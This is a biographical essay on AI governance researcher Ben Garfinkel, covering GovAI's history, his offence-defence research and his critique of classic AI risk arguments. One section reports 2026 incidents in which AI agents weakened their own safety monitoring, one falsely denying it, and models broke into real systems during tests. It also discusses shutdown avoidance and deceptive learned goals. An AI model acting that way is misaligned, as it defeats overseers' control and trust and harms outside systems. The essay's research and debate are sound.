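# Ben Garfinkel: From Yale and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to Director of GovAI

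## Education and entry into AI governance

Ben Garfinkel is an AI governance researcher and the Executive Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in Washington, DC and London. He has led it since 2021, and GovAI's *Team* page still listed him as Executive Director in November 2026. His GovAI biography lists his research interests as the security implications of AI, the causes of war, and the difficulty of forecasting risks from technology.

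AI governance is the study and practice of how institutions, laws and norms shape the development and use of AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who founded the group that Garfinkel now runs, gave it a more ambitious aim in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a machine learning conference in December 2017. He described a global design problem of finding the norms, policies and institutions that would give the best chance that advanced AI benefits people. He added that people can study a technology's risks because attention might reduce them, without believing that the risks are likely or that the technology is harmful on balance.

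Much of the early work in AI governance happened at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research institute that opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Its staff studied questions affecting humanity's long-run prospects. In early 2017 FHI divided its research into four areas (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). Macrostrategy covered what is at stake for the future of humanity, AI safety covered computer science techniques for making systems safer, and biorisk covered dangerous pathogens. AI strategy, the area closest to Garfinkel's work, covered how geopolitics and governance would affect the development of advanced AI. The institute was small and expected to spend about £1.3 million that year.

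### From Yale to Oxford

Before working on AI governance, Garfinkel earned a BS from Yale University in Intensive Physics, the more demanding version of Yale's physics major, and in Mathematics and Philosophy. GovAI's biography doesn't give his graduation year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes him in its profile *Ben Garfinkel* as a strong believer in learning across disciplines, which fits his later move from physics to the study of international politics.

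In 2016 Dafoe, then an assistant professor at Yale who worked on peace between great powers, started the Global Politics of AI Research Group. Garfinkel was a founding member, according to GovAI's post announcing its relaunch as a nonprofit in October 2021. In GovAI's 2021 annual report, Garfinkel wrote that he had spent five years within the organisation before he took charge of it, which is consistent with that account. Both statements come from GovAI, so the second adds little independent support, and neither describes his work in the Yale group.

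Garfinkel was at Oxford the following year, according to FHI's records. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) describes individual researchers' projects but does not include him. In its third-quarter update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that he had been researching case studies and issues of international governance relevant to advanced AI, and had also looked into the political significance of blockchain, a technology that lets many parties keep a shared record without a central authority. He probably started at FHI around the middle of 2017, but the third-quarter update, which announced the arrival of other newcomers, gave no start date for him.

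Dafoe was also moving from Yale to Oxford. In the autumn of 2017 he still led the Yale group, but he had taken a year's sabbatical to work at FHI, where he and Carrick Flynn, another researcher, were organising a strategy team. The Oxford effort had no settled name yet. At a conference in Boston that year, the host introducing Dafoe's talk referred to the "AI Politics and Policy Group". At the end of 2017, FHI launched it under a longer-lasting name, the Governance of AI Program, with Dafoe and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who headed FHI, as co-directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). The program would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on future advanced systems.

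In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended funds for Dafoe's research while he was at Yale. It then recommended a gift of £323,646 to Oxford so that he could lead the work at FHI.

In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) replaced the program, still within FHI and with Dafoe as director. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* describes the field as "in its infancy". The first publication it presents is a research agenda, which lists many open questions to orient newcomers. Dafoe wrote most of the agenda and thanked Garfinkel, among many others, for comments and related work.

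This succession of groups explains why sources disagree about GovAI's age. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its 2021 announcement that it would leave Oxford, GovAI dated its founding to 2018 and mentioned the Yale group and the Oxford program only in a footnote, as predecessors. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, also gives 2018. GovAI's website now places the founding at Yale in 2016, treats 2018 as the year GovAI became an academic centre at Oxford, and omits the 2017 program. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, which Garfinkel signed, also refers to ten years since the founding.

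The research group dates from 2016, and the centre with the present name from 2018. The earlier date is more useful for tracing Garfinkel's career because, according to GovAI, he was there from the start. The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* describes GovAI as beginning at Oxford, which fits only the later date. But that biography is unreliable for these years, since it places Dafoe's Yale professorship before 2016, whereas FHI listed him as an assistant professor at Yale in late 2017.

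### Consultant and research fellow

Garfinkel also worked as a research consultant for OpenAI at some point before the summer of 2019. Monrad and Stehlík mention the job in one line of their introduction to *An Interview with Ben Garfinkel, Governance of AI Program Researcher*, published in June 2019 by The Politic, a Yale student magazine. They do not give dates or describe the work, and GovAI's biography omits the job. OpenAI was also one of the institutions behind a report on the malicious use of AI that Garfinkel co-authored, but Monrad and Stehlík do not link the report to his consulting.

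Garfinkel was a Research Fellow at FHI by June 2019, according to the same introduction. In October 2021, GovAI also described him as a Research Fellow and said he headed FHI's AI Governance Team. *2022 Fellow Ben Garfinkel*, a profile from Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, still listed him as a Research Fellow at FHI. His fellowship therefore continued into 2022 and overlapped with the start of his time in charge of GovAI.

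### What the Oxford group did, and why

Garfinkel told his interviewers, Monrad and Stehlík, that the program had started about a year earlier, which fits the 2018 centre better than the 2017 program, although both he and the interview's headline used the older name. Some of his colleagues tracked who was using AI and for what, which could involve translating documents that showed how parts of the Chinese government or Chinese technology companies saw AI and where they were investing. Others analysed particular risks, such as the misuse of existing systems, or studied competition between countries and between companies. The group also used opinion polls and forecasts in this work. It hoped to make concrete policy recommendations eventually, but Garfinkel said that most of the work so far was about "clarifying the landscape".

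His own projects were a comparison of AI with earlier transformative technologies, the malicious use report, a paper on whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and unpublished work on cryptography.

In January 2019, GovAI's *About us* gave the group's focus as "transformative AI", meaning systems whose long-term effects might be as deep as those of the industrial revolution. Yet much of the daily work Garfinkel described in the interview concerned the present or the next few years, and he explained why.

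He first sorted risks by how soon they might arrive. In the near term, he expected machine learning to help attackers find software flaws and automate parts of a cyberattack. He also worried about drone attacks on individuals and about fake video that would weaken people's trust in evidence. His longer-term risks were autonomous weapons, which might make conflicts escalate faster, and job losses large enough to cause political trouble. The most distant risk on his list was artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do everything people can. He found it very hard to say anything concrete about a world with such machines.

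Garfinkel still saw grounds for concern in history. He argued that the course of human life had changed abruptly twice before. The Industrial Revolution went fairly well for living standards and political liberty, though it also widened the gap between countries. The Agricultural Revolution was worse, because although it made civilisations far more capable, it seems to have left people less healthy and less free, in more hierarchical societies. If AI were to cause a third such change, people could not assume that the result would be good.

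Garfinkel named two long-run problems that could turn out to matter most. One was how to preserve political freedom when most people can no longer contribute anything through work. The other was the alignment problem, or how to ensure that AI systems do what people want once those systems handle enough of the world's tasks. But he separated a problem's importance from the case for working on it now. He said long-run risks were still so speculative that policy work could hardly target them, so much of the group's research was "agnostic" about which of them would materialise.

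The positive case for agnostic work is that intense competition and poor coordination make every other problem harder to solve, so research that eases rivalry should help across many possible futures. Garfinkel put work on credible commitments in the same category. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, such as an AI developer's promise to meet a safety standard or stay out of a line of research. Outsiders cannot easily check such a promise, but they may trust it more if the developer's staff feel safe reporting violations. Garfinkel credited Miles Brundage, a former FHI colleague, with work on this idea and on historical precedents such as whistleblowing programs. He also thought that near-term policy work could build institutions able to deal with larger problems later.

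The argument depends on how much institutions that cope with today's misuse of AI would help with a much stranger problem in twenty years. Garfinkel's main historical evidence was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control treaties and a crisis hotline despite their hostility. This is decent evidence that rivals can cooperate, but weaker evidence that institutions built for one problem will handle a much stranger one well, and he offered no case where they had.

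He also acknowledged that AI suits arms control less well than nuclear weapons do. Enriched uranium is hard to hide, whereas an AI project leaves a small physical footprint, and its data centre may be far from the team that uses it. An inspector who found the computers could not easily tell what they were for, and the owner of a finished system could pass it on by sending a file. Nuclear agreements can also rely on a clear distinction, since a state either has the bomb or does not. Garfinkel expected rules about AI to depend on vaguer questions, such as whether a developer had met a safety standard. Private companies further complicated arms control because they funded and carried out an unusually large share of AI research. These difficulties do not refute the case for studying coordination, but they made success uncertain in the work he thought most broadly useful.

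Garfinkel's advice to the US government was to give officials more access to technical expertise and to make a concerted effort at forecasting, which as far as he knew did not exist. He was especially concerned about "threat inflation", or overrating a rival's capabilities or hostility, as American officials had repeatedly done with the Soviet Union. He thought people spoke of an AI arms race with China partly because they similarly overestimated how competitive Chinese research groups then were, and that they confused a contest for profit or prestige with a military one.

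When Monrad and Stehlík asked Garfinkel whom he most admired, he chose the philosopher Bertrand Russell, because horror at the First World War had moved Russell from abstract work to public advocacy. Garfinkel's own turn from abstract work was less dramatic, but it also led him to questions about war.

### The doctorate

Garfinkel studied for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in international relations. According to GovAI, his thesis explored the role of economic growth in promoting international security. The 2019 introduction in The Politic lists only his Yale education, so he may have started the DPhil later, though the introduction may have just left it out.

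Scholars have long debated how economic growth affects the likelihood of war. Growth may discourage war because rich countries have more to lose from fighting and less to gain from seizing land. It may also encourage war, because it funds larger armies and because a power that is declining relative to a faster-growing rival may prefer to fight early. GovAI's description of Garfinkel's thesis suggests that he was mainly interested in the peaceful effect, but it does not give his conclusion or method. The topic is close to Dafoe's earlier research on the "liberal peace", the observation that liberal states seldom fight one another. It is also relevant to AI, since a technology that speeds up growth would change the odds of war if growth affects them. It is unclear whether the thesis discussed this.

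GovAI has given different accounts of whether Garfinkel completed his DPhil. Its website describes him as "studying for" the degree after Yale, while GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes him as "receiving" it, in an otherwise almost identical sentence. Oxford Martin School's *Ben Garfinkel* calls him a "Postdoctoral Researcher" in its heading, a title that normally requires a doctorate, but the text below describes him as still studying for the degree. In 2022 the Foresight Institute also described him as a student.

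He probably finished the doctorate between 2022 and early 2025, and the websites kept an older sentence. "Studying for" would have been accurate when written, whereas "receiving" would be an error if he had not earned the degree. Still, the only explicit statement that he holds the doctorate is in the annual report of the organisation he runs. An entry for his thesis in Oxford's research archive would settle the question and supply a title and date, but none of these biographies cites one.

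## Research on security and the case for AI risk

Garfinkel's doctorate was on war, and his early publications also dealt largely with security. In February 2018 he and 25 co-authors, with Miles Brundage as lead author, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that looked about five years ahead. They forecast that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and therefore more common, make some new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. Their examples ranged from hacking to drone attacks and political manipulation.

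Defenders can also use AI, so cheaper attacks may not give attackers an overall advantage. Garfinkel examined this problem with Dafoe the following year.

### When more spending helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Scholars of war have often expressed it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that this definition implies that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They thought the balance could shift even if both sides increased their spending in proportion.

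To study this, Garfinkel and Dafoe used a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives an attacker's expected success after investing A against a defender who invests D. They measured the balance in two ways. "Ratio-for-success" is D divided by the smallest A that brings the attacker a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's expected success as A and D grow in a fixed ratio. When such a measure first rises with investment and later falls, they call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

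Their first case is a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads troops evenly along the border, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. Cover favours the defender, so the attacker needs a larger force to break through at any point, but each side can usefully place only so many troops there. In their example, the border has ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, and at most one unit of troops per side fits at a point.

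If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it against the tenth of a unit defending one point, and 0.8 units get through after losses. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is just enough to stop the attacker's entire force.

The second case is the search for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers and users. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one, an attacker who spends A units of effort against a defender who spends D can expect to gain A × (N − D) / N zero-days, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N.

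For example, if a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw independently with probability p, attackers will on average find 100p(1 − p) flaws that defenders miss.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | Flaws that only attackers hold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

When attackers and defenders both search a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra searching by both gives attackers more to exploit. As both keep searching, defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, leaving few that only attackers know about.

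Garfinkel and Dafoe generalised from these cases that OD-scaling will appear if four conditions hold: full coverage of any one weak point defeats an attack there, defenders can eventually achieve full coverage everywhere, attackers can find gaps before that, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more of these points. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of them because they would get in one another's way. If both sides fire more missiles, more of the attacker's missiles hit the ship. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe thought full coverage more plausible for drone swarms, though far from certain.

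The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its mathematics. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that much larger armies on both sides would have helped the Germans against the Normandy landings in 1944, because the Germans could have properly defended every beach where they thought a landing likely. The example illustrates the mechanism but cannot test it. They also took no position on whether easier attack makes war more likely, which scholars dispute. Their main contribution was to draw attention to quantity. People already understood that technology can create new forms of conflict or change the character of old ones, but AI can also multiply the number of drones or discovered flaws at little extra cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote about the subject for policy readers in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (December 2019).

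### Finding flaws without fixing them

In their zero-day model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, that developers introduce no new flaws during the contest, and that added effort uncovers flaws at a constant rate until none are left. In an appendix, they relaxed these assumptions and concluded that reasonable changes left the basic mechanism intact. Greater overlap would help defenders, and automated tools may well overlap more in what they find than human searchers do. They called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

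The model also assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it, as though finding a flaw were the same as fixing it. This assumption is less obvious but matters more in practice. If defenders instead fix only a share f of the flaws they find, attackers in the illustration can use 100p(1 − fp) flaws. When f is one half, the three numbers become 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5, and the later fall disappears. Under these assumptions, more searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find.

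Figures from late 2026 suggest that repair lags far behind discovery. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted model with which to secure their software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The rate should rise as maintainers work through the reports.

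Attackers have not exploited most of the newly discovered flaws. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). But the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. So far, the evidence looks more like the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve than the later part. The test is imperfect because their model leaves out attackers who learn of a flaw only when someone publishes it.

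Garfinkel also wrote about cryptography, which interested him politically as well as technically. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) is an introduction to blockchains and techniques for computing on confidential data. Secure multiparty computation, for example, lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing it to one another. The report updated a paper from September 2017, in which he gave more prominence to fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data that stays encrypted, and considered eight speculative predictions about the long-term consequences of these technologies (Garfinkel, 2017).

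### Objections to the classic arguments

Garfinkel is better known for questioning the arguments that brought many people into his field. By 2018 he was doing so publicly, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global. He noted that only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants targeted risks from AI, but that the movement's career advisers were presenting AI safety and governance as especially promising work. People were choosing careers partly because of these arguments, so it mattered whether the arguments were sound.

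Garfinkel's best-known treatment of the case for AI risk is an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It was published in July 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, that he had recorded it about a year earlier. In the interview, he challenged arguments from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Bostrom, the head of FHI, and from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk whose work influenced the book.

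Garfinkel restated his objections in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. As he reconstructed the classic argument, it begins with a sudden leap in progress that produces an AI system, perhaps a single one, capable enough to take over the world. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal, including one no person would want. Instrumental convergence is the idea that, for most goals a system might have, it would help to avoid being switched off, and perhaps to restrain or harm the people who could switch it off. The conclusion is that such a system would probably do terrible things to people.

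Garfinkel thought the sudden leap implausible from the start. He compared the classic version to an economy that grows a thousandfold in a day after a period of little change, though he admitted that his numbers might be exaggerated. One of his interviewers raised human evolution, where a modest change in brains seems to have enormously increased abilities. Garfinkel replied that progress has sped up before, but not on anything like this scale.

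He also thought the argument rested on an outdated picture of AI. In the classic story, a system rewrites its own code, becomes better at programming, and repeats the process at great speed. Modern systems get their abilities mainly from training, which takes large amounts of data and computing power over a long period, so changing the training code does not instantly make an existing system more capable. This is a good objection to the idea of an overnight leap, but a weaker one to rapid progress over months, because AI systems could still speed up research on the next system.

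Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. In 2020, however, he questioned the assumption, often paired with it, that developers first make a system capable and then separately give it a goal. In machine learning, the same training usually shapes both. For example, a household robot rewarded only for removing dust might throw out the furniture to do so. Its developers would have to teach it more of what people want before it was useful enough to sell. If this holds generally, developers will have to solve much of the alignment problem just to make their products work.

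Garfinkel objected to instrumental convergence on the grounds that a claim about most possible systems is weak evidence about the systems people will build. Most possible designs for an aeroplane, he said, have some of the windows open, but engineers do not pick designs at random. He also imagined training a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. Adding a million more branches beyond the fork would greatly increase the number of journeys that require the train to keep going, but would not make it harder to train the train to stop. Hear This Idea's hosts suggested that a sudden leap could rescue the argument, because developers would have no time to correct the first powerful system. Garfinkel agreed that a slower process gives people more chance to notice their mistakes. He thought the early writers had not shown that the claim about possible systems applies to the ones people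 will build, though he did not think this was impossible to show.

He still did not dismiss concern about AI. In the 2020 interview he also discussed political instability and "lock-in", in which a set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change. He was unsure how much anyone could do about either. He could not easily see what people living through the agricultural and industrial revolutions might have done to improve the distant future.

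### Replies, and how models behaved in 2026

The toy train is an easy case because the trainer can see where it stops. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described a harder one in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A system might learn a different goal from the one its developers meant to reward, yet behave well during training because good behaviour serves that goal for the time being. Developers would then have no bad behaviour to correct. This possibility also weakens the argument that alignment comes with usefulness, since a system with the wrong goal could still be very useful. But it does not show that training will usually produce such a system, which is the step Garfinkel found missing from the older arguments.

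One commenter on the EA Forum argued that the classic arguments were overextended rather than wrong. The commenter thought they gave good reasons to believe AI might be dangerous, and that newer arguments used the same ideas with better premises and more evidence, so the survival of those ideas should increase people's confidence in them. Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite lesson, warning that if the community had taken so long to notice problems with the old arguments, it should also doubt its ability to judge new ones. His warning seems a good reason to be less confident, but it isn't an objection to any particular new argument, which people still have to assess on its own premises.

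Another critic responded with 80 minutes of video, recorded as two presentations to an online reading group. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, the post that introduced them, strongly recommended the interview but noted that a conversation is harder to criticise closely than a formal article. The complaint is fair, because the influence of Garfinkel's work rests heavily on spoken interviews.

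AI companies have since described behaviour that one would not expect from the toy train comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. This resembles what instrumental convergence would predict, because a monitor can stop a system from finishing its task. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

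*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

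These incidents count against the hope that ordinary training will remove unwanted behaviour before developers start using a capable system. They also weaken the claim that AI systems become useful and aligned together, because these systems were highly useful. But reckless persistence at an assigned task is different from a lasting goal of gaining power, and neither company reported evidence of such a goal. The incidents make the classic conclusion somewhat more plausible, but they do not supply the step that Garfinkel said was missing.

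### Carlsmith's report and Garfinkel's own estimate

In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, offered a more careful case for concern. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals.
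2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building such systems so that they are aligned will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
5. The problem will grow until humanity loses power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, an EA Forum summary of the report.

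This version avoids much of Garfinkel's criticism. It does not require an overnight leap, and its third premise is about the systems people would find attractive to build, whereas the classic arguments were based on all possible systems. Anyone persuaded by the toy train example can give the third premise a low probability.

Garfinkel wrote one of the reviews of Carlsmith's report. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own rough probabilities because it considered even loose numbers better than words such as "plausible". In 2023 Hear This Idea listed both the report and Garfinkel's review among his recommended reading.

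In that year's interview, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. He said this was below the average in his field, where an estimate of 20% was not unusual. He did not think anyone should hold such a number firmly, because people disagree about where to start and about how much each piece of evidence should count.

Garfinkel expected that closer study would probably make the danger from AI look smaller. He reasoned that someone who has heard only a few considerations about a risk may, by bad luck, have heard mostly the frightening ones. For example, a person who hears that bees pollinate crops and that bees are dying may become alarmed, then calm down on learning that most food does not depend on them. He thought that worries about runaway climate change had followed the same pattern. For AI, he gave perhaps a 10%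 chance that the opposite would happen and that the arguments would prove very strong once someone filled the gaps, like a valid proof with some lines missing.

Garfinkel thought other harms were more likely. He saw a more than 10% chance that automation would lead to a loss of political freedom, a risk he had raised in 2019, and now added automated law enforcement to the causes. He thought it similarly likely that people would mishandle ethical questions about AI systems, including whether some of them are conscious. His 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* was also about the future of democracy.

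Even so, Garfinkel ranked unsafe AI as the top priority for people who want to influence the long-term future. He argued that almost everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend, so developers would have good reason to adopt reliable ways to make systems safe, or at least to identify unsafe ones, if researchers found them. If developers released dangerous systems before then, the damage could be permanent. More safety research and less hurried releases could therefore make a lasting difference. He could not identify a similar way to have a lasting effect on the decline of democracy, because competition might undo whatever people agreed.

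How rushed the releases will be depends on who is competing. Garfinkel could not imagine an American company releasing a product that it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, because its managers would rather ask the government to stop both them and their rivals. He could much more easily imagine a company dismissing a speculative 0.25% risk. Rival states worried him more, because no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them and the loser may face military defeat. He cited the Manhattan Project, where, by some accounts, physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test even though a few of them thought it had a small chance of igniting the atmosphere.

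## How GovAI left Oxford and Garfinkel came to lead it

Garfinkel took charge of GovAI in 2021, when Dafoe went to work for an AI company and GovAI left the University of Oxford. By the time of his 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, he had little time for research, and he said that running GovAI had taken up much of his energy in recent months.

### Why GovAI left the university

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to GovAI, its status as an Oxford research centre depended on Dafoe holding a dual appointment, which Oxford would not allow. GovAI therefore decided to become an independent nonprofit.

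This account comes only from GovAI and does not include the university's reasons. GovAI also did not say whether it considered asking another Oxford academic to direct the centre. Dafoe's move made some change necessary, but it only partly explains why GovAI left Oxford.

GovAI had other reasons to leave Oxford. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which it expected to have much lower administrative overhead and more room to expand. Most of its community worked outside Oxford, at companies, think tanks and other universities.

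The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), GovAI's home at Oxford, was in serious administrative difficulty. According to FHI's own history, the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020. GovAI did not mention the freeze in its announcement, though a centre inside FHI would probably have struggled to grow under it. In his note for GovAI's 2021 annual report, Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had brought more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. Dafoe's new job probably determined when GovAI left, but GovAI had good reasons to leave anyway.

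### From planned co-leader to Acting Director

In its first announcement, GovAI said that Dafoe would continue as a co-leader but did not name anyone to share the job. It mentioned Garfinkel only as one of five people from FHI who were likely to be "prominently involved", if the university approved. The others were Alexis Carlier, Anne le Roux, Toby Shevlane and the philosopher Toby Ord.

The EA Forum's entry on GovAI dates its independence to June 2021. That is probably the date of the first announcement, when GovAI was still forming a board and raising money.

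When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, it had dropped the plan for Dafoe to be a co-leader. Garfinkel led the organisation as Acting Director, while Dafoe, as President, advised it and collaborated on research. Dafoe already led DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. Garfinkel's five years with the group made him a natural candidate, but GovAI did not explain the change of plan, describe a search for a director or say who had chosen him.

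When GovAI left the University of Oxford, Garfinkel continued to head FHI's AI Governance Team there while also leading GovAI. GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI.

Garfinkel wrote in the 2021 annual report that managing the transition was GovAI's main priority that year. Over several months, the staff completed the departure from Oxford, arranged for a charity to sponsor GovAI, reorganised its management and raised $3.8 million for the coming years. He particularly credited le Roux, Carlier and Markus Anderljung, GovAI's Head of Policy. He also thanked funders including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

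GovAI also created an advisory board with five members:

- Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy
- Allan Dafoe
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Toby Ord
- Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington

### The objection to DeepMind's link with GovAI

Before the relaunch, a commenter on the EA Forum objected to the plan for Dafoe to co-lead GovAI. The commenter argued that a DeepMind employee who helped to lead GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over the regulation of AI companies, because it could affect Alphabet's share price. The objection applied to any work on regulation that GovAI avoided as well as the work it did. The commenter quoted questions from GovAI's research agenda about when states should intervene in AI development and what legal tools they could use to control AI companies, and asked how Dafoe's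 new job would affect that research.

As part of the original objection, the commenter claimed that Alphabet had a legal obligation to try to maximise its share price. In January 2022 the commenter withdrew this claim, calling it "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", but stood by the main argument. The correction barely weakens the objection, since employees may want to protect their employer, or their own prospects there, whatever the company's legal duties are.

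In its reply, GovAI agreed that such conflicts needed careful handling and said it would continue to study regulation. It described most of its policy work so far as cautious, rarely taking a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet settled its rules, but expected to ask people to withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behaved. It also wanted a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority. After the relaunch, GovAI published its principles on conflicts of interest, including a statement that it did not currently accept money from private companies.

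Withdrawing from a decision works well when the decision is clearly defined. It does less to address the commenter's worry that GovAI might avoid certain work, because a project that nobody proposes never reaches a decision. Putting Garfinkel in charge addressed more of the problem, since Dafoe no longer shared formal control. GovAI did not say whether the objection influenced that change. Dafoe still had considerable influence as President and as a member of the advisory board, which he later chaired.

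GovAI's publications suggest that it was still studying regulation. In the month of the relaunch, it published *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the US government's legal tools for shaping AI research, development and use. Garfinkel and Dafoe were two of its eight authors. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, so he was helping to write about government powers that might affect his employer.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), several of its researchers later helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which considered requiring developers of the most advanced models to obtain a licence. This is some evidence that GovAI's link with DeepMind did not keep it from discussing strict rules, but it is not decisive, because a large company may benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet.

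### What the current policy covers

Under the conflict of interest rules still on GovAI's website in May 2026, people with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also avoid giving opinions that could bias it. GovAI says it does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations and will refuse any donation it believes could compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

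The rule about for-profit organisations is clearer than the 2021 one, which referred to "private companies". The commenter had asked whether that included publicly traded companies such as Alphabet. The commenter had also wanted GovAI to rule out taking such money in future, because even the possibility of future funding could create a conflict. The new rule still allows GovAI to take it later, because it includes the word "currently".

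The page also still described Dafoe as chair of the advisory board and GovAI as a sponsored project, although neither had been true since 2024. So readers cannot tell whether GovAI has reviewed the rules since then.

Funders other than companies could also influence GovAI. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's entry, compared with just over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Cotra, who sat on GovAI's advisory board, worked for Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. This raises a similar question about independence, although the forum dispute concentrated on DeepMind.

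The same commenter later asked about a donor whom GovAI had named in its 2021 annual report. GovAI then removed the name because the donor wished to remain anonymous. It said the donor was a nonprofit whose funding came from outside the AI industry. This answers the concern about industry funding, but outsiders cannot verify it.

### Independence in two stages

GovAI writes in the short history on its website that it left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a tax-exempt charity under US law. Although it left that year, it did not become legally independent until 2024.

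In the meantime GovAI relied on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that lends its legal and financial structure to a project without its own. GovAI first named the Centre for Effective Altruism as its sponsor, and in later documents named Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the centre.

Under the arrangement, Garfinkel had the final say on important decisions within GovAI, except those better suited to the advisory board or the sponsor's trustees. The trustees had formal authority over GovAI as a whole. GovAI had promised to follow the advisory board's recommendations, although they were not binding.

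In 2024 GovAI separated from Effective Ventures and set up legal entities in the United States and the United Kingdom. The US entity is a 501(c)(3) organisation and controls the British one, a nonprofit company. Each has its own staff and board. GovAI later described 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation, which is more consistent with this sequence than with the shorter account on its website.

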